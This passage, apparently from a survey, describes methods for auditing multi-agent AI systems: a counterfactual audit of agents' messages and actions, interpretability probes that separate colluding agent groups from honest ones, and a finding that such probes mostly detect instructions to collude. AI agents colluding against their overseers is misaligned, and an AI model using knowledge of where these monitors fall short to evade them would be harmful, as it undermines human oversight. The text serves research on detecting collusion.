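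*Colosseum* (2026) presents a way to audit agents' messages and actions together. It defines the group's shared goal explicitly, then calculates how the result would have changed if some of the agents had acted differently. A watermark should not systematically affect the audit of actions.

Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) used probes to separate colluding groups of agents from honest ones, almost perfectly in some tests. But Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that such probes mostly detect whether an agent was told to collude, not whether it decided to.
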